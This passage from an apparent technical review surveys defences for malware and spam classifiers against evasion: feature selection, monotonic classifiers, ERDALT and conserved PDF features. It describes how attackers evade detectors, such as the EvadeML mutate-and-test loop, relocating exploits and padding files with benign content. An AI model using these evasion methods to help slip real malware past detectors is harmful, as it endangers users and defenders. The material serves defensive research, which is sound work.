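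Adding random noise is a poor way to simulate an attacker who changes whole words. On a linear classifier, random noise shifts the score by an amount proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For example, a classifier with a single weight of 1.5 has a weight vector of length 1.5, and one with 16 weights of 0.5 has a weight vector of length 2. If a sample scores 1 on both, noise is more likely to change the label given by the second. But an attacker who can change one feature by 1 can evade the first by lowering its score to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while the second's score falls only to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

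Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, also rely on noise, but need only one trained classifier to score the features. They shuffle each feature's values and record the loss of accuracy, which measures importance, then add a little noise to the feature and record the change again, which measures sensitivity. After dividing each measure by its total over all features, they compute

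resilience = importance + (1 − sensitivity)

The researchers build several feature lists from these rankings, train a classifier on each list with noisy data, and classify each case with a few of these classifiers chosen at random. An attack that always succeeded against an ordinary SVM succeeded 32.5% of the time against this ensemble, and 51.5% of the time against a version without the feature selection. The researchers acknowledge that they tested it on only 600 artificial samples with 10 features.

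The resilience score is also flawed because it can be the same for a useful feature and a useless one. A feature responsible for 40% of the importance and 40% of the sensitivity gets 0.4 + (1 − 0.4) = 1. A feature with no importance and no sensitivity gets 0 + (1 − 0) = 1. If shuffling and noise affect the features in the same proportions, every feature scores 1.

Zhang, Li and Ren (2024), a different group from the inventors of the original method, also use random voting. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, they run the original forward selection until every feature has been added, training a classifier after each addition. A random, odd-numbered group of these classifiers then votes on each sample. They report much better resistance to evasion on spam, malware and handwritten digits, but the method needs more computation than the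 original, testing 125,250 subsets for 500 features. The feature lists are also nested, so every classifier uses the first feature selected and most use the first few, which gives the attacker some obvious targets. An attacker can also resubmit a rejected file. If a malicious file has a 30% chance of passing each time, at least one of ten copies will get through 97% of the time.

A more promising way to save computation is to put the attack inside an embedded method, so that one training run both selects features and prepares for small changes to them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, do this with a neural network that gives each feature a direct linear connection to the output. A Lasso-like penalty acts on these connections, and when a feature's connection falls to zero, the rest of the network must ignore that feature too. For each training sample x, the method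 takes a single step r of fixed length in the direction that increases the error fastest, and then minimises

(1 − α) × error on x + α × error on x + r

together with the penalty. No one has to train a separate classifier for each subset, and one step takes far less work than a search for the cheapest evasion. The researchers tested it on medical spectra, public benchmarks and coloured digits, where it improved accuracy on shifted data by 4.4%. They did not test it on malware or spam, and the step r can raise or lower any feature slightly, which few real attackers can do.

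Ordinary selection methods take even less computation. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* found that ranking features by mutual information or by shuffling reduced the damage from attacks fairly consistently, while an ordinary form of backward elimination often made it worse. The paper did not test evasion attacks tailored to each sample. Its measure of damage can also mislead, because it records only how far accuracy falls under attack. If selection lowers accuracy without an attack from 95% to 80% and leaves accuracy under attack at 60%, the measure improves by 15 points even though the classifier is no more accurate under attack.

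No one has yet shown, on real malware or spam, that any of these methods can match the original with less computation. The original is still a reasonable choice for a few hundred features. For thousands, capping the weights as in Sec-SVM is more practical, and it has been tested on a large set of Android apps.

### Attacks that the simulation leaves out

Feature selection can only choose from the list of features it receives. In the PDF experiment, the list came from the first 1,000 files, so a keyword that first appeared later had no feature, and no value of λ could add one. If every feature on the list is easy to imitate, S will be low for every subset, and the algorithm will return the least bad subset. A designer who sees low scores for every subset should revise the feature extractor.

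S also reflects only the attack that the designer simulated. When S counts changed words, it does not favor keeping "cash" as a guard against spammers who write it instead of "money". The designer could instead measure changes using Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence classes, provided that the classes include the discarded words, since spammers will switch to those.

The smallest change that evades the classifier in feature space may also not correspond to any working file. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the simulated attacker to changes that real attackers can make, such as those produced by tools that disguise code. The search may then miss evasions that need smaller changes, but every evasion it finds will correspond to a real file.

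Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show how to obtain such a set from examples. They run the extractor on a program before and after an alteration and subtract the first vector from the second. If malware replaces the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx, the difference is −1 for the CreateFile count and +1 for the CreateFileEx count. Their detector learns combinations of features that the recorded alterations cannot lower, which here could be the sum of the two counts. A designer could instead give the recorded differences to the simulated attacker during selection. Either way, the protection depends on the examples, as Gimenez and colleagues say of their own detector, and an alteration missing from the examples may still evade detection.

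## Using features an attacker can change in only one direction

Many features of a program are easy to change in only one direction. For example, a malware author can easily make a program import a library it never uses, but removing one it does use may break the program.

*Asymmetric feature selection* means choosing features by who can change them, in which direction and towards which class, as well as by predictive power. Attackers want malware to pass as benign but have little reason to make benign files look malicious, and adding content to malware is often much easier than removing it. A designer can exploit both asymmetries by keeping features that the attacker can raise but not lower, and by training a *monotonic classifier*, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature value rises.

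### Why additions cannot lower the score

Suppose the classifier flags a file x, and the attacker adds content to it. If additions can only raise the features, the new vector x′ satisfies x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i. Then:

1. g(x′) ≥ g(x), because the classifier is monotonic.
2. g(x) ≥ 0, because the classifier flagged x. So g(x′) ≥ 0, and the classifier flags x′ too.

This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows every weight.

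A linear classifier is monotonic if it has no negative weights. The six-word toy spam filter has two negative weights, −2 for "meeting" and −0.01 for "thanks". If the designer drops both words and leaves the other weights alone, adding a word can no longer lower an email's score. But the filter also loses its evidence that an email is honest. An honest email that contains "cheap" and "meeting" used to score 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5 and pass. It now scores 0.5, so the filter flags it.

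The new filter is also no harder to evade for a spammer who can disguise words. The email about cheap watches still scores 3, and writing "che4p" and "prof1t" lowers that by 3.5, to −0.5, so the spammer still needs two changes. Monotonic classifiers make more sense for programs and documents, where removing something may break the attack.

In Zhang and colleagues' PDF experiment, attackers could only add keywords, so the selection method similarly favored keywords that are more frequent in malware. Suppose a malicious PDF scores 2. A keyword that is more frequent in benign files might have a weight of −0.5, so the attacker could add it five times and lower the score to −0.5. A keyword that is more frequent in malware would have a positive weight, so adding it would only raise the score. Lists with more of these keywords therefore tend to be harder to evade, which the selection method rewards.

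This was only a tendency, because the classifier in that experiment used an RBF kernel. Adding many malicious keywords could move a file away from all known malware and lower its score. With a monotonic classifier, adding those keywords could not lower the score.

### Sorting and converting the features

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) developed a procedure for Windows programs, starting with 13 categories of features from an earlier detector. The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does.

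For each yes-or-no feature, they asked what an attacker could change without much effort or risk to his malware:

| What the attacker can easily do | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| Neither set the feature to 1 nor clear it to 0 | Keep it |
| Set it but not clear it | Keep it |
| Clear it but not set it | Swap the two values, then keep it |
| Both | Drop it |

They dropped five categories of features, including the internet addresses a program contacts, the metadata in its header and the names of its mutexes. Mutexes are locks that some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice. They also dropped sequences of Windows function calls, because an attacker can break up a sequence by inserting a call that does nothing. This left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

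Some of the information they kept was not one-way in its original form, so they converted it:

| Original information | Problem | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from a trusted company | The attacker can remove it but not obtain it | 1 if the program lacks that company's signature |
| Number of files opened, written and so on | It is a count, not a yes-or-no feature | 1 if the count is at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with one feature per threshold |
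| Name of the packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | The attacker can switch to another packer | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Library loaded at the start or while running | The attacker can switch between the two | 1 if the program imports the library either way |

The signature feature lets the classifier use evidence that a program is benign without letting the attacker add it. Incer and colleagues included only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then checked the list by hand. Without this restriction, an attacker could create a new key and sign malware with it.

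The thresholds guarantee that extra activity never changes a feature from 1 to 0. A program that opens 40 files has a 1 for every threshold up to 32. If it opens 30 more, the feature for 64 also becomes 1. With ranges, extra activity could change a 1 to 0. A program that writes three files would have a 1 for "2 to 4", and writing two more would change it to 0. Some names in the paper's list of important features, such as "FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4", look like ranges, although the text describes thresholds. If the experiments did use ranges, the guarantee would not cover those features.

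Incer and colleagues then trained XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Under the monotonic constraint, whenever a tree splits on a feature, the branch for higher values can't give a lower output than the branch for lower values. XGBoost applies the same limits to later splits within each branch. Each tree is therefore monotonic, and so is the sum of their outputs.

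### What the constraint costs

The data covered more than 1.1 million programs and 5.7 million scans from 2011 to 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained a classifier on 500,000 earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. Splitting by date keeps the classifier from learning about malware that did not yet exist.

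On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary XGBoost classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the date. Incer and colleagues call the average difference, about 13 points, the cost of security. But the monotonic classifier had fewer features as well as the constraint. Without results for an ordinary classifier on the shorter feature list, we can't tell how much of the loss came from dropping features.

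Both classifiers deteriorated without retraining. These are the results for the ones trained on scans from before 22 March 2013, with false positive rates in brackets:

| Test scans starting | Monotonic classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 57% (1.0%) | 68% (0.9%) |
| 18 November 2013 | 55% (4.6%) | 67% (5.7%) |
| 3 February 2014 | 49% (9.1%) | 58% (9.6%) |
| 3 June 2014 | 44% (4.6%) | 47% (3.8%) |

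False alarms also rose, so the later detection rates would have been even lower if the threshold had been adjusted to keep false positives at 1%. A monotonic classifier can fail to recognise new malware even if it resists additions to malware it already recognises.

To recover some of the lost detection, Incer and colleagues combined the two classifiers and flagged a program if either one did. In one combination, a monotonic classifier that detected 55.85% of malware and an ordinary one that detected 69.36% together detected 72.87%, at a false positive rate of 1.10%. An attacker who only adds to a program cannot hide the 55.85% that the monotonic classifier catches, but may be able to hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier catches.

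The designer can choose how to divide the false alarms between the two:

| Detected by monotonic classifier | Detected by ordinary classifier | Detected by either | Combined false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.19% | 71.88% | 72.21% | 0.98% |
| 55.85% | 69.36% | 72.87% | 1.10% |
| 61.99% | 58.77% | 70.24% | 1.10% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of malware protected against additions rises by almost 25 points, while overall detection falls by only 2 points. On this data, there is little reason to use the ordinary classifier alone. Across the five dates, combinations with about the same false positive rate as the ordinary classifier detected 75% of malware on average, the same share as the ordinary classifier alone.

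### When attackers can remove features cheaply

Incer and colleagues describe their detector as one "that cannot be evaded". Their proof supports this only for attackers who cannot lower a feature's value. They did not test the detector against any attacks, and they acknowledge elsewhere that real attacks involve more than additions.

Some of their features are probably easier for an attacker to clear than they assume. They dropped mutex names because malware authors can easily change them, but kept the names of files that a program opens or writes. One of the features that most improved the trees' predictions records whether a program opens "C:\Program Files\SAItest.txt". If malware creates a file itself, its author can presumably rename that file as easily as a mutex.

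Attackers can sometimes obtain trusted signatures. Microsoft reports that malware authors have impersonated legitimate companies to get trusted certificates. Trusting only signers with a long clean record helps, but it may not stop an attacker who steals one of their signing keys.

Malware can also conceal the functions it imports. In Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025), Aditya Sood of the networking company Aryaka says that the malware families TrickBot and PlugX store hashes of function names instead of the names. The malware looks up the real functions only when it runs. A detector that reads the import list without running the program would miss these functions. Incer and colleagues' sandbox might still detect the library loading.

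Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, tested monotonic classifiers against removals. They trained XGBoost-style decision trees on 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a PDF's object tree contains a certain path. They also trained neural networks to withstand limited sets of insertions and deletions by minimising an upper bound on the error that any change in the set could cause.

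They then calculated the share of 3,416 malicious PDFs that each classifier would still flag after the worst possible change of a given kind. A "branch" here is everything under one of the 42 nodes just below the root of the tree:

| Classifier | False positive rate | Any insertions | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 99% | At least 8% | No guarantee |
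| Network trained on insertions or deletions in one branch | 0.56% | No guarantee | 99.7% | 85% |
| Network also trained on unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 89% | 99% | 59% |

The low figures for the monotonic classifier understate its robustness, because many of the deletions would also destroy the exploit. In one attack, Chen and colleagues evaded the monotonic classifiers on every malicious PDF by changing at most 15 features, but none of the files they built with those changes was still malicious.

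Another attack made random changes to real PDFs and kept the ones that lowered the score, using a sandbox to check that the files were still malicious. It made little progress against the monotonic classifier because it sometimes deleted the exploit. Chen and colleagues then added a step that moved the exploit to another place in the document from which it could still run, so the attacker could delete the original path without losing the exploit. With this step, the attack needed at most 10 feature changes per file to evade the monotonic classifier, and only one for at least one file. Evading the network trained on one-branch changes took at least 263 feature changes per file. The network also trained on unlimited insertions still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attack.

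An attacker who moves the exploit is substituting one feature for another, so a designer should check the audit's list of alternatives before assuming that attackers can change a feature in only one direction. Conserved features, which malware needs in order to work, would give a stronger guarantee.

### Features that fall when content is added

A monotonic classifier also needs a feature extractor whose values don't fall when an attacker adds content. Suppose 20 of a program's 100 text strings are suspicious, and the extractor records this as 20%. The attacker can lower the figure to 5% by adding 300 harmless strings. If the extractor recorded the number of suspicious strings instead, the value would stay at 20.

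*Against All Odds* (2020) describes a defence that won an evasion competition and included a monotonic model alongside other detectors. The paper warns that dividing features by a total lets an attacker lower the values of malicious features by adding other content. Gimenez and colleagues raise the same objection to histograms of the bytes in a program's strings.

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab made both the extractor and the classifier monotonic in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018). Their detector reads a log of what a program does, and each new line can raise but never lower the probability that it calls the program malicious. This is useful while the program is still running, because later harmless activity can't reverse a malicious verdict and an analyst can see which event triggered it. The model was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary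 one on complete logs.

### Monotonic neural networks

A neural network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease. Constraining only the last layer is not enough. For example, a network might compute

h = max(0, 2a − b)

and give h a positive weight in the output. With a = 1 and b = 0, h is 2. If the attacker raises b to 2, h falls to 0 and the malicious evidence disappears before it reaches the output.

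Herzog and colleagues tested both versions on Android malware. Their strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the model, always evaded the network when only the last layer was constrained, but no attack succeeded when every layer had non-negative weights. They also summarise an earlier study by Fleshman and colleagues (2018), in which non-negative weights eliminated evasion for linear models and nearly eliminated it for a neural network.

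The cost depends a good deal on the kind of model. Herzog and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, and ranges from 0 to 100:

| Type of model | F1 without the constraint | F1 with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
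| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets does better partly because of how it combines evidence. It converts each text string in an app into a list of 200 numbers, then keeps the highest number in each position across all the strings. If a suspicious string has 0.9 in one position and the attacker adds a hundred strings with 0.1 there, the highest number is still 0.9. A final linear layer with non-negative weights then calculates the score. The part of the network that converts the strings needs no constraint, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a network whose weights are all non-negative.

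MalSets also uses every string in the app, which reduces a problem with monotonic classifiers. If a benign app has all the features of a piece of malware, a monotonic classifier must score the app at least as high as the malware, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of the malware when the vocabulary has 10,000 strings, 14% when it has 100,000 and 3% when it includes all strings. Larger vocabularies also raised the F1 of most of their monotonic detectors by about 4 points.

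Monotonic classifiers are relevant to the dispute over how many features to keep. An attacker who can only add content cannot exploit extra one-way features in such a classifier, and these features can help separate malware from benign files.

Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In one test, Herzog and colleagues retrained their detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps, while an attacker altered all the malware. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4 with or without the attack. The version without the constraint fell from 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being chosen for labelling. The constraint therefore raised F1 by about 2 to 8 points when all the malware was altered, and lowered it by about 10 when none was. A designer who expects only occasional attacks may do better with an ordinary detector and frequent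 retraining, or with both kinds of detector together.

### Monotonic models in Microsoft's antivirus

Microsoft added monotonic logistic regression models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' work as the inspiration. The models use only features that count as evidence that a file is malicious. They ignore digital signatures, whereas Incer and colleagues' classifier treats the lack of a trusted signature as a sign of malware. Ignoring signatures is safer when attackers can obtain trusted certificates, as they did for LockerGoga, a ransomware family that appeared in early 2019. But it gives up one of the few signs of a benign program that most attackers can't imitate.

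The company says that its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones but catch some attacks that the ordinary ones miss because the malware contains benign features, so it runs both kinds. It had deployed three monotonic models, one of which blocked malware on about 200,000 devices a month. This deployment is better evidence of practical value than a laboratory test, but the evidence comes from the company itself and doesn't show how many of the attackers added benign content on purpose.

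Incer and colleagues flag a program if either classifier does, which preserves the guarantee for everything the monotonic classifier catches. Microsoft uses another model to combine the outputs of all its classifiers. A learned combination like this preserves the guarantee only if low scores from the other classifiers can't override the monotonic one.

### Limiting the size of a change instead

Feature-convex classifiers, which Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2023, use only the first asymmetry, which is that attackers want malware to look benign. The attacker can change features in either direction, but only by a limited amount.

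In the simplest case, the malicious score g is a convex function of the features. A convex function never drops below any of its tangents, so for any altered sample x′,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · (x′ − x)

where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the score at the original sample. If g(x) is positive, the classifier must still flag x′ as long as

‖x′ − x‖ < g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, the most damage that one unit of change can do. Suppose malware scores 3 and the largest entry in the gradient is 0.5. An attacker whose budget is the sum of absolute changes then needs a total change of at least 3/0.5 = 6. In the full design, an extra function first transforms the features, and the designer divides the limit by the most that this function can stretch a distance.

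The guarantee applies only to malware, since the same inequality does not protect benign samples, whose scores are negative. It also requires the benign samples to fit inside a single convex region, somewhat like the boundary that a one-class detector draws around normal data. The size limit is a serious weakness for malware, because an attacker who can add thousands of useless imports will exceed almost any limit. These additions would not affect a monotonic classifier.

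### ERDALT

Gimenez and colleagues also introduced ERDALT, short for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation". They define a detector as robust if no sequence of alterations an attacker can make will change its output from malicious to benign.

The paper proves that a monotonic classifier is robust if no alteration can lower any of its features. It also proves a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on some set of processed features. For example, the detector's own verdict can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No alteration can change a robust detector's 1 to a 0, and flagging every program with a 1 is a monotonic rule. This construction starts from a robust detector, so a designer who doesn't already have one still has to find suitable features.

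ERDALT tries to learn such features from recorded alterations, by training a linear layer L followed by a monotonic network. A penalty during training pushes L towards

L(δ) ≥ 0 for every recorded change δ

When an attacker makes several alterations, the resulting feature changes δ₁, δ₂, … add up. L is linear, so it maps their sum to L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …, which is nonnegative if every term is. The inputs to the monotonic network therefore can't fall, and neither can the score. This guarantee holds only for the recorded changes, and only if training satisfies that condition exactly.

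Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they chose by hand because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce their values. They trained classifiers on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, then ran eight attacks on each of 200 detected malware samples, each limited to 60 seconds. The attacks altered real programs and preserved their function.

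They also tried a simpler method, which keeps every EMBER feature that none of the recorded alterations had lowered. This method selects asymmetric features using examples, whereas Incer and colleagues relied on their own judgement. The table shows some of the results. AUC is the probability that a random malicious program gets a higher score than a random benign one.

| Features and classifier | AUC | Samples that resisted all attacks |
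|---|---|---|
| EMBER, ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER, monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER features never lowered, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| EMBER features never lowered, monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| 40 features chosen by hand, random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
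| 40 features chosen by hand, monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |

The monotonic constraint alone made the neural network on EMBER features both less accurate and easier to evade. This may be because EMBER contains features, such as histograms, whose values can fall when an attacker adds content. The choice of features seems to matter more than the constraint. Adding ERDALT's linear layer without the constraint raised resistance from 82% to 91%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

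Help Net Security reports that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training, but Gimenez and colleagues describe the two as similarly robust. With adversarial training, a random forest had an AUC of 97.6% and resisted about 95% of the attacks. The simple selection method did better than ERDALT on both measures when combined with a random forest. ERDALT can use features that the simple method must discard, such as byte counts that are safe only in combination, but this did not give it an advantage here.

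A random forest has no guarantee against additions, so the tests are the only evidence for its 100%. With 200 samples and no successful evasion, the true success rate of these attacks could still be about 1.5%, and different attacks might succeed more often. The monotonic trees on the same features are guaranteed to resist the recorded alterations, but their AUC is 8.5 points lower. A designer who can generate realistic alterations should try the simple selection method first, and use the monotonic version if attackers are likely to combine those alterations in ways the tests did not cover.

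## Finding features that malware cannot drop

An attacker can rearrange most of a malicious file but has to keep the parts that do the harm. For example, a PDF that attacks by running JavaScript code in the PDF reader has to contain the code and something that starts it. *Conserved features* record parts like these, so an attacker cannot change one of these features by itself without breaking the malware.

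In *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues experimentally identified features that malware cannot drop and used these features to make simulated attacks more realistic. The paper is an early version of their 2019 study of realizable attacks.

### Conserved, one-way and predictive features

A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and a program can arrange them in a tree. A *structural path* is the list of names that leads from the top of the tree to an object. Chen and colleagues describe a sample file in which an entry called /OpenAction points to a malicious script that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker who deletes the path /OpenAction/JS may get the file past a detector, but the file no longer does any harm.

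Many features that predict malware well are not conserved, and some conserved features predict nothing:

| Property of the malicious PDF | Helps predict malware? | Conserved? |
|---|---|---|
| It names no author | Yes | No, the attacker can add a name |
| It contains /OpenAction/JS | Yes | Yes, the exploit needs it |
| It contains /Pages | Hardly, since harmless PDFs have pages too | Yes, the file needs it |

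Tong and colleagues attribute features such as a missing author field to attackers' laziness. Attackers had no reason to fill in the field, but they can easily do so once a detector checks it.

Conserved features also differ from one-way features, such as the lack of a trusted company's signature. That feature is not conserved, because the malware would work just as well with a signature.

A file format's specification is not enough to identify conserved features. PDF scripts are often stored in streams, which have a length field. According to Chen and colleagues, many PDF readers can decode a stream without the correct length, so malware authors can delete the field to evade a detector.

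### Four detectors and an attack on real files

Tong and colleagues studied two detectors that use a PDF's structure and two versions of a third that uses its content. All four were SVMs with an RBF kernel.

| Detector | What its features record | Features |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Whether the file contains each structural path | 6,087 |
| Hidost | The same, after merging paths with the same meaning | 961 |
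| PDFRate, real-valued | Keyword counts and positions, file size, author, dates | 135 |
| PDFRate, binary | The same information as yes-or-no values | 135 |

SL2013's designers collected 658,763 PDFs with more than nine million different paths and kept only the paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files, which removed more than 99.9% of them. They later redesigned SL2013 as Hidost to make evasion harder. The original PDFRate is a random forest with 202 features, but only 135 of them are publicly documented, so Tong and colleagues used an existing reconstruction. All of these detectors are at least about 99% accurate on ordinary test files.

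The main attack, EvadeML, edits real PDFs. The attacker needs no knowledge of the features or the training data but must be able to submit files and see their scores:

1. Make 48 altered copies of a malicious PDF. Change each object with a probability of 10%, by deleting it, swapping it for an object from a benign PDF, or inserting a benign object after it.
2. Score each copy with the detector, and open it in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously.
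3. Stop if a copy passes the detector and still works. Otherwise, keep the most promising copies, alter them again and go back to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

EvadeML's developers reported that it evaded SL2013 with all 500 of their malicious test files. Tong and colleagues found a small error in the implementation and measured a success rate of about 84%.

### Retraining on real and simulated attacks

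The researchers then tried to harden each detector through rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they ran the attack on 40 malicious PDFs and retrained the detector with the altered versions added to its training data. They stopped when the attack found no new evasions or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one version of this loop, the attack was EvadeML. In the other it was a feature-space attack that minimised

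g(x′) + λc(x′, x)

where g is the detector's score and c the cost of the changes, usually just their number. This attack could switch any feature on or off.

To test the results, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious PDFs. The table shows the share of these files for which it found no evasion:

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attacks |
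|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 60% |
| Hidost | 2% | 99% | 70% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

Feature-space attacks were a poor substitute for real ones when hardening the structural detectors. A toy detector shows one way this can happen. It has four yes-or-no features and the score

g = 3J − M − O − V − 0.5

where J records whether the file contains /OpenAction/JS, and M, O and V record three harmless paths that are common in benign files. The detector flags a file if g is zero or more.

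A malicious PDF that contains only J scores 2.5. The smallest feature-space attack sets J to 0, which lowers the score to −0.5. Retraining on this vector makes the detector more likely to flag files that contain none of the four paths, including harmless ones. A real attacker would keep J and add M, O and V, which also lowers the score to −0.5, but the retraining data contain no such file.

Tong and colleagues also tried penalizing the simulated attacker more for changing features that are more common in malware than in benign files, on the theory that these matter more to the attack. SL2013's robustness fell to 10%, lower than without any retraining. One reason may be that how common a feature is in malware is a poor guide to whether the malware needs it. The penalty for changing a feature that is common in malware was also at least ten times as large as in the experiments with equal penalties,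 so the attacker may have changed too little for the retraining to help.

The paper does not establish why PDFRate behaves so differently, and the researchers were surprised that its binary version resisted EvadeML without retraining. A likely reason is that a count can keep rising as the attacker adds content. If a real-valued detector treats length as a sign that a file is benign, 500 extra pages lower the score more than 5 do. If the count is converted to a yes-or-no feature, additions past the threshold have no effect.

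Feature-space retraining brought the real-valued version to 100% robustness but made it worse on ordinary files. Its AUC fell slightly below 99%, and the loss was largest at false positive rates below 15%, which include any rate usable in practice. Retraining on EvadeML kept the AUC above 99.9%. Part of the improvement in robustness may have come from flagging more files of every kind, because Tong and colleagues measured robustness at each detector's default threshold, not at a common false positive rate.

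The test also favoured retraining on EvadeML, since the same attack produced the training examples and took its benign objects from the same PDFs.

### Deleting objects one at a time

To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues took apart working malware and checked when it stopped working. They used the 40 PDFs from the retraining experiment and did the following for each one:

1. Delete one object, rebuild the file and open it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the object's structural path is not conserved. If it detects none, the path is a candidate. Repeat this for every object.
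2. Replace the object at each candidate path with an object from a benign PDF, and open the file again. If the malicious behaviour is still there, drop the candidate.

The replacement step removes paths where the file needs some object but not the malicious one.

The 40 files gave different lists, so the researchers combined them. They started with every path that was conserved in at least one file, then dropped a path if

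files in which it was not conserved ≥ 3 × files in which it was

If /OpenAction were conserved in 10 files and not in 24 others, the researchers would keep it. If it were not conserved in 30 others, they would drop it, along with paths that depend on it, such as /OpenAction/JS. They used a factor of 3 to favour keeping paths, because letting a simulated attacker delete an exploit seemed worse than restricting him too much.

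The method found eight conserved features in SL2013:

| Part of the PDF | Conserved paths |
|---|---|
| Scripts stored under a name | /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS |
| Action when the file opens | /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S |
| Pages | /Pages |

Hidost has the same features except /OpenAction/S, seven in total. For the binary version of PDFRate, the researchers deleted each conserved path from the malware and checked which features changed from 1 to 0. They found four conserved features this way, two of which record JavaScript keywords. They did not define conserved features for the real-valued version.

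Deleting objects one at a time can miss a conserved feature. Suppose a PDF has two copies of an exploit, one under /OpenAction and one under /Names. Deleting either copy leaves the other working, so the method would classify both as unnecessary, even though the malware needs at least one of them. Combining results from many files helps only if most of the other files rely on a single copy.

### Why ordinary selection misses these features

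Feature selection normally keeps features that help distinguish malicious files from benign ones. The feature /Pages does not help because both kinds contain it, and keeping both /Names/JavaScript and /Names/JavaScript/Names adds little if they nearly always occur together.

Tong and colleagues compared their lists with those chosen by a linear SVM with the L1 penalty. They first adjusted the penalty to keep as many features as there were conserved ones, then weakened it until the selection included every conserved feature:

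| Detector | Conserved features | Number found by an L1 list of equal length | L1 list length needed to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate, binary | 4 | 1 | 83 |

For PDFRate, a designer would have to keep 61% of the features to be sure of including four.

The researchers also trained two versions of SL2013 with only eight features each. The version that used the eight features chosen by the L1 penalty did better in ordinary tests, with an AUC of more than 99%, but EvadeML evaded it easily. EvadeML failed on all 100 files against the version that used the eight conserved features, which had an AUC of just under 95%.

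The perfect score against EvadeML is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the features by making the same kinds of edits that EvadeML makes. The detector also performed poorly at low false positive rates. Benign PDFs can contain JavaScript too, and eight features provide little other information to distinguish them from malware.

### Holding conserved features fixed

It works better to keep all the features and use the conserved ones to restrict the simulated attacker. Tong and colleagues added one condition to the feature-space attack:

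x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i

In the toy detector, the attacker can therefore no longer set J to 0. He has to add M, O and V instead, so retraining now uses the example that was missing before.

| Detector | Feature-space retraining | The same with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 60% | 87% |
| Hidost | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% |

The AUC was about 99.9% or higher for all three. Binary PDFRate's robustness could not improve further, but keeping its conserved features fixed improved detection at low false positive rates.

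For SL2013, the researchers then added 4,496 training examples, each made by giving a benign file's vector all the features of a randomly chosen malicious file. This raised robustness to 94%, compared with 96% from retraining on EvadeML, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 test files.

Fixing a feature can also restrict the simulated attacker too much. If a malicious PDF starts its script through /OpenAction, the condition forbids adding /Names/JavaScript, even though this is easy to do. The simulated attacker therefore cannot move the script from /OpenAction to /Names/JavaScript, although a real attacker might.

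### Testing with other attacks

Two further attacks tested whether the retrained detectors could resist more than EvadeML. The *mimicry* attack adds content to a malicious PDF to make it resemble a benign one. It tries 30 benign targets for each malicious file and keeps the best result. Tong and colleagues could use it only on PDFRate, because it was built for that detector. All the retrained versions resisted it well, and those retrained in feature space did slightly better.

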